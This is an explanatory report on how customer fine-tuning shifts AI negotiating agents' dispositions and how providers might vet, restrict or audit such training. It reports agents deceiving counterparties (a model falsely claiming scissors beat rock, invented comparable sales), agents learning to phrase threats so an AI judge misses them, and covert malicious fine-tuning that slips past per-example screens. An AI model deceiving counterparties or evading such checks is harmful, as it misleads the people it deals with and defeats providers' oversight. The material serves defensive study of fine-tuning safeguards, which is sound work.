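This explanation fits the 14B seller. After reward training, it captured about 40% of the available gain on average, counting failed negotiations as zero. After imitation, it could not have captured more than about 34%, because it closed so few deals. The explanation fits the 8B buyer less well. It closed about 70% of workable deals after each stage, so when reward training halved its share per deal, its average gain fell from about 28% to 14%, even though the reward was supposed to encourage profit.

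The rest of the score may be responsible. An agent could earn up to 1.5 points for correctly formatted actions and consistent offers, but at most 1 point for its share of the gain. A quick, accommodating negotiation gives an agent fewer chances to make a formatting error or contradict an earlier offer. The researchers did not test this, and they describe the work as a pilot with one training opponent.

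SocialRL's price rewards used nearly the same formula, a share of the gain for a deal and zero for no deal, yet its buyers became tougher. So a developer cannot predict the direction of a change from the training method or even the main reward formula. The examples, the opponents, the starting model and the minor parts of the score can all affect the result. A provider that hosts the model therefore has reason to test it after training as well as read the customer's data.

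### Why reward training erodes cooperation

A purchasing agent and a regular supplier's agent will deal with each other many times, and each can do better over the years by leaving the other a fair share. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested what ordinary reinforcement learning does to agents in this position. They trained models from several families in three social dilemmas, games in which each side gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do.

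The simplest was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of ten rounds, both agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The researchers labelled the choices A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. An agent's points in a round were:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

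All the models started with higher average scores than players that always defect, and all drifted towards defection during training. A run took about six hours on a single H100, a common AI training chip.

The reason lies in how training assigns credit. The agent plays many games, and for each choice the training program compares the points that followed with the average for comparable games. The difference is the advantage. Choices with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one become less likely. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, whatever the first agent does, then choosing cooperation over defection changes the first agent's expected points in that round by

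3q − [5q + (1 − q)] = −(1 + q)

This is negative for every value of q, so each update makes cooperation rarer. The effect is strongest when q is close to 1, because defecting gains the most against an agent that reliably cooperates. Yet if both agents cooperate with the same probability p, each earns an average of 1 + 3p − p² points per round, which rises from 1 when neither cooperates to 3 when both always do. Both scores therefore fall as each agent updates to improve its own score against the other's current behaviour.

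Retaliation can make defection unprofitable. Tit-for-tat, for example, starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. An agent that defects against it once gains 2 points immediately, but loses 3 points in the next round if it then cooperates while tit-for-tat defects. With later points discounted by 10% per round, the net result is 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent this because it counts points from later rounds. But the agent needs an opponent that already retaliates, and the untrained models evidently did not retaliate reliably enough.

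The other two games were closer to bargaining. In Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Their private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine which agent values each coin at 10 points and which at 1. After sending one message each, the agents state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each receives a proportional share. They earn the most together, 100 points a round or an average of 50 each, if they report their hands truthfully and leave all the coins to the agent who values them more.

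After training, the agents reported their hands truthfully but still asked for all ten coins. Each got five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. In the third game, which had several kinds of items, public values and no messages, the agents also learned to claim as much as possible of everything. In these two games, Qwen models briefly scored above the level of greedy play before falling back to it, while Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play. The loss of initial cooperation is therefore clearest in the prisoner's dilemma.

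Training can also turn an agent into an exploiter of one particular counterparty. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights against a fixed copy of gpt-oss-120b, which ran with little reasoning. After about 50 steps, the smaller model began to win at the larger one's expense, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which gpt-oss-120b accepted. A firm that can obtain a copy of its supplier's agent could privately train its own agent to exploit it in the same way.

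### Changing the reward or the update

An obvious remedy, rewarding each agent for both agents' total points, produced near-perfect cooperation in Trust-and-Split, with 49.9 points each. But against greedy agents, these cooperators earned 17.5 points to their opponents' 50.6, and few deployers would accept an agent so easy to exploit.

Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that three of them had earlier developed with others for small neural networks. Each agent still works towards its own points, but the training program changes the credit for a choice in round t to

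credit = A(t) + βγ · B(t) · [γA(t−1) + γ²A(t−2) + …]

A is the agent's own advantage and B is the other agent's. The number γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of older rounds, and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has been doing well lately, the sum in brackets is positive and the update favours choices that help the other agent. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and the update favours choices that hurt the other agent.

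Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the other side, and that β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 2.43. The total credit is then −1 + 2.43 = 1.43, so cooperation becomes more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −3.43 and cooperation becomes less likely. Over many games, this teaches the agent to return good treatment and punish bad treatment.

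In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3 points per round when they played each other, compared with 1.0 when the researchers set β to zero. In Trust-and-Split they averaged about 41 points, compared with 29. Against greedy agents in that game they earned 26.2 points to their opponents' 30.0, a much smaller loss than the unconditional cooperators suffered. But they took somewhat more than their fair share from agents that always cooperated.

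The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy behaviour, and all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, failed and eventually produced malformed text. Training also requires the other agent's advantages, and therefore its rewards, which a customer training on its own sales records will not have.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents by ordinary reinforcement learning against fixed copies of the Advantage Alignment agents. The new agents learned to cooperate because greedy play no longer earned them more reward. This shows that the disposition can influence a counterparty that is still learning. The researchers did not train the Advantage Alignment agents further, as a customer might. If that customer rewarded profit against suppliers who never retaliate, each update would again favour taking more.

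## Choosing what customers may train

Customers can run training like this only if they have the weights or can use a service that changes them. A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse all fine-tuning, offer it only to customers it has checked, limit the training methods and rewards, or let anyone with an account fine-tune its model. This choice comes before any data screening and determines how much data there is to screen.

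### Closing the service

OpenAI is moving to the first option. It closed its fine-tuning service to new organisations in May 2026 and, in July, to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 it will accept no new training jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models will stop running when their base models retire. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists five models that customers can fine-tune: three sizes of GPT-4.1, one version of GPT-4o, and o4-mini, the only one that can be trained by reward. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions. The other three retire on 14 January 2027. A firm that trains a purchasing agent at the last opportunity will be able to use it for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown,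 which it offers in some cases.

OpenAI did not give reasons when it published this timetable, but it gave some in an email to developers. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email, in which the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. These reasons concern cost and demand, and the email as quoted does not mention safety.

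Closing the fine-tuning service stops customers from retraining the model. If the service had been closed, the wholesaler in the opening example could not have accidentally trained its agent to bargain less firmly, though it could still have told the agent to accept first offers.

Customers lose several benefits when a developer restricts fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's guide, fine-tuning lets them use more examples than fit in a single request, shorten prompts, avoid putting sensitive data in every request, and make a small, cheap model good at a narrow task. Firms whose agents bargain also lose a way to repair a bad default, such as the training Sadab and colleagues used to teach a small model to refuse. A developer that forbids such training has to get the default right for every customer or fix it for them.

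### Vetting customers

Providers already vet customers for some models, mostly to control who uses them. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed US government clearance to use OpenAI's newest model that June. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Neon that Google offers only for defensive work it has approved.

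A provider may also require approval for training simply to limit who can try an unfinished feature. In a forum post titled *Allowlist request*, a customer building a real-time interview tool asked Google for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and described tuning for that model as a restricted preview. The provider learns little from this kind of restriction about whether a customer will respect a bargaining default.

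To vet customers for bargaining, a provider would have to ask different questions, such as what the agent will negotiate, with whom, and whether the customer will promise to keep certain defaults. A known firm with an account to lose has more reason to keep that promise than an anonymous one. But vetting does little to prevent accidental changes like the wholesaler's, since the wholesaler would have passed any background check. Many of the changes in the experiments on customer training were also side effects.

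A vetted customer may also resell its agent to firms the provider has never checked. Since November 2026, Google has let resellers attach an anonymous identifier for each end user to their requests, so Google Cloud can trace a violation to one user without acting against the reseller's whole project. This helps only after Google has noticed a violation.

Vetting causes delays, takes staff time and can unfairly exclude customers. Small firms and independent researchers are likely to find the checks hardest to pass, and some of those researchers may want to test whether dispositions survive training.

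### Limiting methods and rewards

A provider could accept training examples but no rewards, or let customers choose from a few rewards it has written. Google and Amazon give customers more freedom. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, customers write their own reward functions for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and training adjusts an adapter. Google Cloud's *Quickstart* shows how to connect the training job to a scoring program at an address the customer supplies. The job needs only a score for each answer, so Google could run it without examining how the program produces the score.

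Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, also lets customers supply their own grading code, according to its *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* lists a maximum of 20,000 prompts for Amazon's own Nova models. That limit would do little to protect a bargaining default, since Sadab and colleagues reversed one model's behaviour with 842 examples.

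A provider that wrote the reward could build a default into it. Suppose the customer's score for a negotiation runs from 0 to 1, and the provider subtracts 1.5 whenever the agent carries out a threat. A negotiation with an executed threat then scores at most −0.5, which is worse than failing to reach a deal, so the reward would never favour carrying out a threat.

This works only if the training games include threats that the other side refuses. If none occur, the penalty never applies, and the agent's behaviour could still drift as a side effect of whatever the training rewards. The provider also needs a reliable way to recognise an executed threat. If another language model judges this, the agent may learn to phrase its threats so that the judge misses them.

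Letting customers train only on examples would not solve the problem either, because imitating persuasive dialogues produced the largest collapse that Sadab and colleagues found. Such a limit can also hinder people who want to train in a good disposition, as Oesterheld and colleagues found with OpenAI's service. Limits on methods suit a provider that knows which objectives it wants to exclude. They restrict customers most on tasks where results are easy to score but good examples are hard to write, which is often true of negotiation.

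### Open self-service

Google offers the clearest current example of self-service fine-tuning on a closed model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists the steps: the customer picks a model, uploads examples, adjusts a few settings and clicks a button. The steps include no review of the customer or its purpose. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, fewer than Sadab and colleagues used. On 20 November 2026, it made this kind of tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That month it also announced three newer Gemini 4 models, and the announcements list many features but not tuning.

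Other providers have narrower offers. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists mainly Amazon's own models and Meta's open Llama models. The only Anthropic model listed is Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024. Mistral AI's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* marks the French developer's self-service tool as deprecated and no longer actively supported. Mistral now promotes Forge, which its head of product described to VentureBeat as a platform for enterprises and governments to customise models.

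Tinker, a training service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers more control. They write a simple script for a single processor, and Tinker spreads the work across many chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Under the company's *Service Terms of Use*, customers may download certain open models after training them. The company asks them to confirm that they are not under sanctions, and it reserves the right, but accepts no duty, to monitor their training. In a free tier for researchers, it forbids customers to train or download its own models.

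Self-service fine-tuning is cheap for the provider to run and lets customers experiment without asking permission. Customers can still override the developer's bargaining behaviour, but the provider has a chance to detect this because the data and the trained model are both on its machines. The provider loses this advantage once the customer downloads the weights.

### Rules that do not mention bargaining

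Thinking Machines Lab has one set of usage rules for its services and another for the weights it releases, and neither mentions negotiation. The service rules forbid fraud, deception and threatening material. They also forbid "commercial solicitation", which, read broadly, could cover an agent that approaches buyers. The lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated July 2026, applies to released weights and modified versions of them. It bans threatening people, running scams and using manipulative techniques to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision.

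The same policy forbids customers from removing a model's safeguards to do something the policy prohibits. Training away a surrogate goal to save money would probably not break this rule, because yielding less often to harmless threats is not a prohibited purpose. Training an agent to make lower opening offers would probably not break it either. An agent that invented comparable sales, as some of the Craigslist buyers did, would come much closer to breaking it.

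The tuning guides from Google, Amazon and Mistral do not cover negotiation either, but these are technical documents, and the companies set out their prohibitions elsewhere.

General wording also leaves it unclear what counts as a threat. A buyer that says it will go to another supplier is making a threat, and nobody should want to ban that. A developer that wants to protect a particular default has to describe it, for example by forbidding customers to train agents to carry out threats that cost the threatener money and serve only to hurt the other side. Both the customer and the provider can test an agent against such a rule.

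### Fixed and adjustable dispositions

A developer could try to fix every bargaining habit, but customers would have good reason to object. Two questions help to decide which ones to fix: who bears the loss if the habit changes, and whether other people need to rely on it. One possible division is:

| Disposition | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not carrying out destructive threats | Fixed | The victim never agreed to the customer's choice |
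| Not inventing facts | Fixed | The other side may pay more because it believed them |
| Firmness on price | Adjustable | The customer is spending its own money |
| Readiness to walk away | Adjustable | The customer knows its alternatives |
| How often the agent gives in to threats | Adjustable | The customer knows what it can afford to lose |
| Treating harmless and harmful threats alike | Fixed while the surrogate goal is on | Threateners have to be able to rely on it |

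Customers have a fair claim to decide how firmly an agent bargains over price, because the agent acts for them and they know their trade, while the developer does not. A fruit wholesaler whose stock will spoil by Friday should concede faster than a dealer in rare coins. If the model bargains for thousands of firms, setting one level of firmness for all of them would also give the developer influence over prices in markets where it has no stake. Harder bargaining costs suppliers money, but they can refuse the price or go elsewhere, whereas someone whose business an agent attacks after a failed demand cannot opt out of the attack.

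The surrogate goal takes up two rows because it combines both kinds of disposition. In the Alice and Bob example, Bob should be free to set how often his agent gives in, but while the surrogate goal is on, the agent has to give in equally often to both of Alice's threats. A provider could let Bob turn the surrogate goal on or off and adjust the overall rate of giving in, while rejecting any training that would make the agent give in to one threat more often than the other. Alice would still need to know that Bob had the goal turned on, so the provider would have to be willing to confirm it to her.

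Providers still need to check adjustable habits, because customers often change them without meaning to. If the wholesaler's training sharply cuts how often the agent refuses first offers, the provider should tell the wholesaler and let it decide whether to accept the change. If training makes the agent carry out destructive threats, the provider should refuse to run the model.

### Keeping a disposition outside the weights

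A developer can also put a disposition outside the model's weights, where fine-tuning does not change it. Mistral AI's *Fine-tuning API (legacy)* lists three ways to steer a model: a system prompt (standing instructions), fine-tuning, and a moderation layer that checks inputs and outputs. The system prompt and moderation layer do not change the weights, and neither does the scaffolding that Oesterheld and colleagues used to rewrite threats.

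For the purchasing agent, the provider's server could receive each supplier's message first and rewrite any surrogate threat in it. The customer's fine-tuned model would then write a reply, and a separate program would check that reply and any accompanying payment or order before they left the server. The customer could train the model to bargain as firmly as they liked without removing the check on destructive threats.

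Instructions are the weakest form of this, since further training can teach a model to ignore them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, sales training did this to instructions to stay truthful. A separate program works whether or not the model obeys, but it can check only what passes through it. If the agent refuses a deal in neutral words and the customer's own software then buys the hostile advertisements, the provider's program receives only the refusal and can't block the purchase.

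A filter also works better on single acts than on tendencies. It can stop a payment for a hostile campaign, but it can't detect from one message that an agent concedes too readily, because that pattern appears only over many negotiations. Server-side control therefore suits most of the fixed dispositions in the table better than the adjustable ones.

Control also depends on who runs the software that enforces the limits. In November 2026, Google Cloud began a limited preview of a gateway for agents on other companies' clouds. It routes the agents' messages to models, tools and other agents through local programs that enforce access and safety policies. This could help a firm restrain its own agents, but the firm configures the gateway and can presumably stop using it. A developer that wants to enforce limits on its customers has to run the checks on machines it controls.

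Providers change their services too. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts on its platform, but it scheduled the feature to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own software. A firm that had stored its agents' bargaining instructions there had to move them.

### Customers who leave for open models

Strict rules may drive customers away. Sawers points out that anyone who loses OpenAI's service can still use adapters for open models. Customers do not need their own chips, because they can train open models through cloud services. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's own open model. Google Cloud lets customers train all the weights as well as adapters, according to its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

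When a customer moves to such a service, the original developer can no longer see what they do, though the new host may still see the training data. But the host did not set the model's bargaining default and may have no record of what it was. If the customer chooses another company's model, that model does not have the first developer's bargaining default.

Whether closing a service does more harm than good depends on how many customers move and how well the provider would have checked them. Suppose that 100 customers would train away a fixed disposition, and that the provider's checks would catch 70 of them. Thirty altered agents would get through. If the provider closes the service and more than 30 of those customers retrain an open model instead, closing it has made matters worse. With checks that catch only 20, closing helps unless more than 80 leave. (These figures are invented.)

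Most ordinary customers will probably not leave. Sawers reports that Laurie Voss, head of developer relations at the software company Arize, said a small elite of companies is training models more than ever, while everyone else now works on prompts, tools and tests. This is one person's view, but it fits OpenAI's account of falling demand. The customers most likely to leave are large firms with their own machine-learning teams. They are also the ones for whom slightly better terms across thousands of negotiations would justify the effort.

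A developer can reduce customers' incentive to leave by offering the adjustable dispositions as settings. It could train soft, moderate and firm versions of the purchasing agent, test that each keeps the fixed dispositions, and let customers choose. This would satisfy a wholesaler that wants a friendlier agent, but not a firm that wants its agent to carry out destructive threats. That firm can turn to an open model as long as capable ones exist. Price also gives a firm with many negotiations a reason to compare open models. Starting with Gemini 3, for example, Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base price to run a tuned Gemini model.

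## Checking training data and trained models

A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models can notice a change in how an agent bargains by reading the training examples, questioning the original and retrained models, and watching the agent in use. Providers already run checks at all three points, but mostly to find content such as violence and hate.

### A job's route through the checks

Suppose the wholesaler uploads its few thousand friendly sales conversations. It has already accepted the provider's usage rules, which set out what the later checks should look for. If those rules don't mention negotiation, and Thinking Machines Lab's don't, there is little reason for the checks to cover it.

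Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the next two steps for GPT-4o and related models. Before training, an automatic screen searches the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. After training, Microsoft's software holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks it if too many replies are harmful in the same four categories. Customers cannot change the thresholds and do not pay for a job that fails either check.

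According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests finished models in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, sensitive data, and harassment that involves violence or serious harm. Each category has its own threshold, and failing one is enough to block the model. No category covers negotiation, so an agent that accepted every opening price could pass all 13.

The last step is to monitor models in use. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among the company's safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, that OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses. Monitoring for misuse and misaligned behaviour would probably miss a purchasing agent that concedes a little too soon.

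Adding tests for bargaining would also add false alarms, which delay honest customers. In a forum post titled *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model they had trained to write plans for analysing data had failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, with the same data and settings, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this, and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

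### What a check on single examples can miss

In covert malicious fine-tuning, a customer teaches a model forbidden behaviour using training examples that each pass inspection individually, so a provider cannot rely on checking items one at a time.

Bargaining data creates a similar problem even when the customer is honest. Accepting a supplier's first price is lawful, polite and often sensible, so no single dialogue like this breaks a rule. The agent's disposition changes because of how often such dialogues occur in the data.

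Suppose a provider keeps a reference set of ordinary negotiations, and the buyer refuses at least one offer in 40% of them. A customer uploads 1,000 lawful dialogues without a single refusal. The screen passes all 1,000, and each decision is correct. But if the customer's data resembled the reference set, about 400 dialogues would contain a refusal, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 15.5

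The customer's total of zero is almost 26 standard deviations below the expected number. The provider could detect the shortfall from a small sample. If it drew 20 dialogues at random from data like the reference set, the chance of finding no refusals would be 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

A count like this shows that the data are unusual, but the customer may have a good reason. For example, a firm that buys from the same few suppliers every week may seldom need to refuse an offer. The count also does not show what the model will learn, since other features of the data may have contributed to the collapse in refusals that Sadab and colleagues found after persuasion training. It is therefore better to test the trained model than to reject the data outright because refusals are missing.

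The provider will also miss any pattern it didn't think to count. A dataset could match the reference set's 40% and still teach weak bargaining if the buyer gives way completely after each refusal. When customers train by reward, they may upload only prompts and a scoring program, with no replies to check. The provider could then run the program on a few sample negotiations, some in which the buyer holds firm and some in which it yields, to see which behaviour scores higher.

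### Reading the whole dataset before training

A language model can read a dataset as a whole and look for patterns that nobody listed in advance. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems can use this approach to predict the effects of training. Each question asked for the probability that training a particular model on a particular dataset would clearly increase a specific failure, such as deception or flattery.

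In their best method, a language model explores a dataset of 1,000 examples, reads 100 to 200 of them and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Another step gives two scores, one for how strongly these patterns push towards the failure in question and one for misbehaviour of any kind. A statistical formula combines the two scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model to be trained already shows it.

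Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The method scored 0.801, while leading models that the team simply asked for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 0.785 when it received the same four numbers as the formula, although its probabilities were less accurate. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore came from the inputs.

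The team also used the method to remove suspect examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the remaining examples usually showed less misalignment than models trained on all 1,000. But deleting the same number of examples at random sometimes worked as well, and the method's benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations. These results support using the method to warn about a dataset more than using it to identify the examples responsible. For bargaining, the provider needs a warning about the dataset, because no single dialogue is at fault.

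People find this kind of prediction hard. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine-learning researchers to read datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each would induce. Many datasets induced several, so a random choice would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right in 63% of trials, and a frontier model was right in 86%. The model's score overstates its skill, because it often chose one behaviour that was correct for two-thirds of the datasets. It chose the particular behaviour Ye and colleagues had in mind in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% by chance. Employees who skim a customer's sales dialogues are unlikely to foresee most side effects.

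Developers can miss side effects in their own data too. Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business-skills data, which turned out after release to have made the model less honest. Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new model considerably more honest but somewhat weaker in adversarial situations, probably because of the omission. An agent that negotiates needs both honesty and some resistance to pressure, so removing a whole dataset can fix one bargaining problem but create another.

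A provider that holds the weights can also look inside the model for early signs of how training would affect it. *Alignment Forecasting* describes a method that averages the model's internal response to the proposed data, then feeds this average into the model before training to see how its behaviour might change. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that the method predicted a rise in one model's preference for pandas from 13.4% to 25.8%, and the preference after training was 30.0%. In another test, harmless-looking examples raised a preference for Ronald Reagan from 9.4% to 98%. But training sometimes moved preferences in directions that the data did not suggest, so one close forecast is weak support for relying on the method.

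An alternative that takes less compute is to train a small model on the customer's data first and test that. Ye and colleagues found the side effects in a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 72% of the datasets had the same effect in all five other models, the largest of which had 14 billion. The figure fell to 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict. These are the datasets a provider most needs to test, and a clean result from a small model gives less assurance about them.

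### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

Once training is finished, the provider can test the model directly. A standard set of questions may still miss harmful behaviour, because some maliciously trained models look safe until someone questions them in the way the attacker intended. The training data may contain clues about how to question them.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) therefore gave an AI agent access to the training data and to the original and fine-tuned models. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset and put the same question to both models. It could also run a test of 330 harmful requests and adapt it to anything suspicious in the data. The agent chose its own steps and finished by giving a risk score from 0 to 10.

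The researchers tested the agent on models produced by eight kinds of attack and on five benign models, in over 1,400 audits with different combinations of tools. With every tool available, the agent flagged malicious models in 56.2% of their audits, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught each kind of attack at least some of the time. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 5% raised detection only to 60.1%.

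These rates come from 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones, with 20 audits per model. The 1% false-alarm rate reflects a single false alarm, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. The five benign models are also a small sample of what customers train. Some of the high scores for benign models were partly justified, because harmless training had slightly weakened the models' refusals.

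Giving the agent more tools did not always help. With no false alarms allowed, an agent with the full set of tools caught 6.2% of malicious models, while one that could only read examples, question both models and run the adapted test caught 45.3%. Repeating the audit helped more consistently. An agent that could only read examples and question the models caught 5.6% without false alarms, but detection rose to 49.4% when another agent reviewed ten such audits and also investigated for itself.

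A single audit with just those two tools cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the training job. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, these audits caught only 20.3% of malicious models. The audits that caught more than half cost more, though Egler and colleagues do not say how much.

### How many alarms are right

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when few customers are malicious. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious, and the agent performs as well as it did with every tool. It flags about 56 of the malicious jobs and 1% of the 9,900 honest ones, which is 99. The share of flags that are right is

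56 / (56 + 99) ≈ 36%

The result depends heavily on the two assumptions about rates:

| Malicious jobs in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | Malicious jobs flagged | Honest jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 100 | 5% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 10 | 1% | 6 | 100 | 5% |

If the provider blocked every flagged job automatically, it would turn away almost two honest customers for each attacker, even at the 1% rate. It would do better to send the 155 flagged jobs to human reviewers, who could not read all 10,000. The 44 malicious jobs that were not flagged would go through unless another check caught them.

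A flag also needs consequences. If each attempt had an independent 56% chance of detection, an attacker who could try three times without penalty would have an 82% chance of evading detection at least once. Closing or suspending the account after a confirmed violation removes most of the advantage of retrying.

A provider's flags are more likely to be right when it looks for accidental changes in bargaining than when it looks for attacks, because accidental changes are likely to be much more common. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 negotiation-related jobs shift a default by more than the provider tolerates, and a test detects 80% of these shifts with a 5% false-alarm rate. The test flags 240 jobs correctly and 35 wrongly, so 87% of its flags are right. Mistakes also do less harm, because for an adjustable habit the provider only needs to tell the customer what seems to have changed.

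### Negotiation probes before and after training

To adapt the auditing agent to bargaining, a provider can replace the harmful requests with short test negotiations, or probes. The original and retrained models negotiate against the same opponents with the same instructions, and the provider compares how often each model refuses, concedes, walks away or carries out a threat. The provider can start with the first-turn refusal check, which is quick.

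The agent can then write further probes based on the customer's data. If all the wholesaler's conversations are with long-standing suppliers, the agent might test whether the model now bargains less firmly with everyone or only with suppliers who claim a long relationship. In the second case, a dishonest supplier could exploit the change by inventing a shared history. A general test could easily miss this change.

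The provider also needs a rule for deciding when a difference is large enough to report. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced one that works like a series of bets. In a simplified version for bargaining, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the retrained model refuses first demands less often than the original. In each round, both models answer the same demand. The gambler's money grows by 40% if only the original refuses, shrinks by 40% if only the retrained model refuses, and stays the same otherwise.

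If the two models refuse equally often, the bets are fair, and the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. The provider can therefore check the total after every probe and report a change as soon as it reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Checking an ordinary fixed-size test after every probe and stopping early would produce extra false alarms.

If training lowers the refusal rate from 86% to 29%, as persuasion training did to Qwen3-8B, the gambler reaches $20 after about 16 probes on average. If the rate falls only to 76%, the gambler needs about 200 probes.

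In the full test, the gambler's money after each probe becomes

new total = old total × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

Here b and b′ are the original and retrained models' scores for the behaviour. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier probes how to bet, so it can detect changes in either direction. The tolerance ε makes every bet slightly unfavourable, so the gambler profits only if the difference between the models exceeds ε.

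In the simplified version, a tolerance of five percentage points means ε = 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Detecting the large change then takes about 18 probes instead of 16. But with those 40% stakes, the gambler would tend to lose money on the fall from 86% to 76%, and detecting that fall would take more than 700 probes even with the best choice of stakes. A provider that wants to ignore small changes therefore has to run many more probes to detect moderate ones.

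Richter and colleagues tested their method on toxic language and translation. They removed the safety training from three models in stages and compared the results with the originals. For Llama 3, the method detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 samples. When they compared a model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

They also trained Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, and every version became more toxic. The most toxic version, which had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than one deliberately trained to refuse less. A provider that tested only the models of customers with suspicious data would have missed the most toxic one.

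For translation, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the difference that changing the prompt made to the original model. The same approach would suit bargaining. The provider could reword the purchasing agent's instructions in a few harmless ways, measure how much the refusal rate changes, and report only changes larger than that.

Testing several dispositions increases the risk of a false alarm. If six independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26%. The provider can bring this back down to 5% by requiring the gambler to reach $120 in each test instead of $20, which takes about 60% more probes.

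Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find isolated changes. A model that concedes only when a supplier uses a particular phrase will behave normally in almost every probe. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) addresses part of this problem by searching task by task. An auditor who has not seen the training data compares the original and fine-tuned models on a fixed set of prompts for each of many tasks, to find which task someone has tampered with. The method assumes that this task is on the auditor's list.

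For bargaining, a provider could keep separate sets for opening prices, delivery terms, contract renewals and threats. It could also use another part of the method, which relies on the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) at each position in a reply. If the chance that a reply opens with "Agreed" rose from 2% to 10%, the provider could see the change with one query to each model. Detecting it from sampled replies alone would take well over a hundred games per model.

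### Measuring the change in the weights

A provider that holds the weights can also compare them before and after training, without running the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, did this for models trained to comply with harmful requests. They first trained reference models on data of known kinds and recorded how each kind changed the weights on average. They then described the change in an unknown model as a mixture:

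change ≈ c × (average harmful change) + n × (average harmless change)

The risk score is c / (c + n), where neither c nor n can be negative. For example, a model with c = 0.3 and n = 0.9 scores 0.25. The score rises with the share of harmful examples in the training data but does not estimate that share directly.

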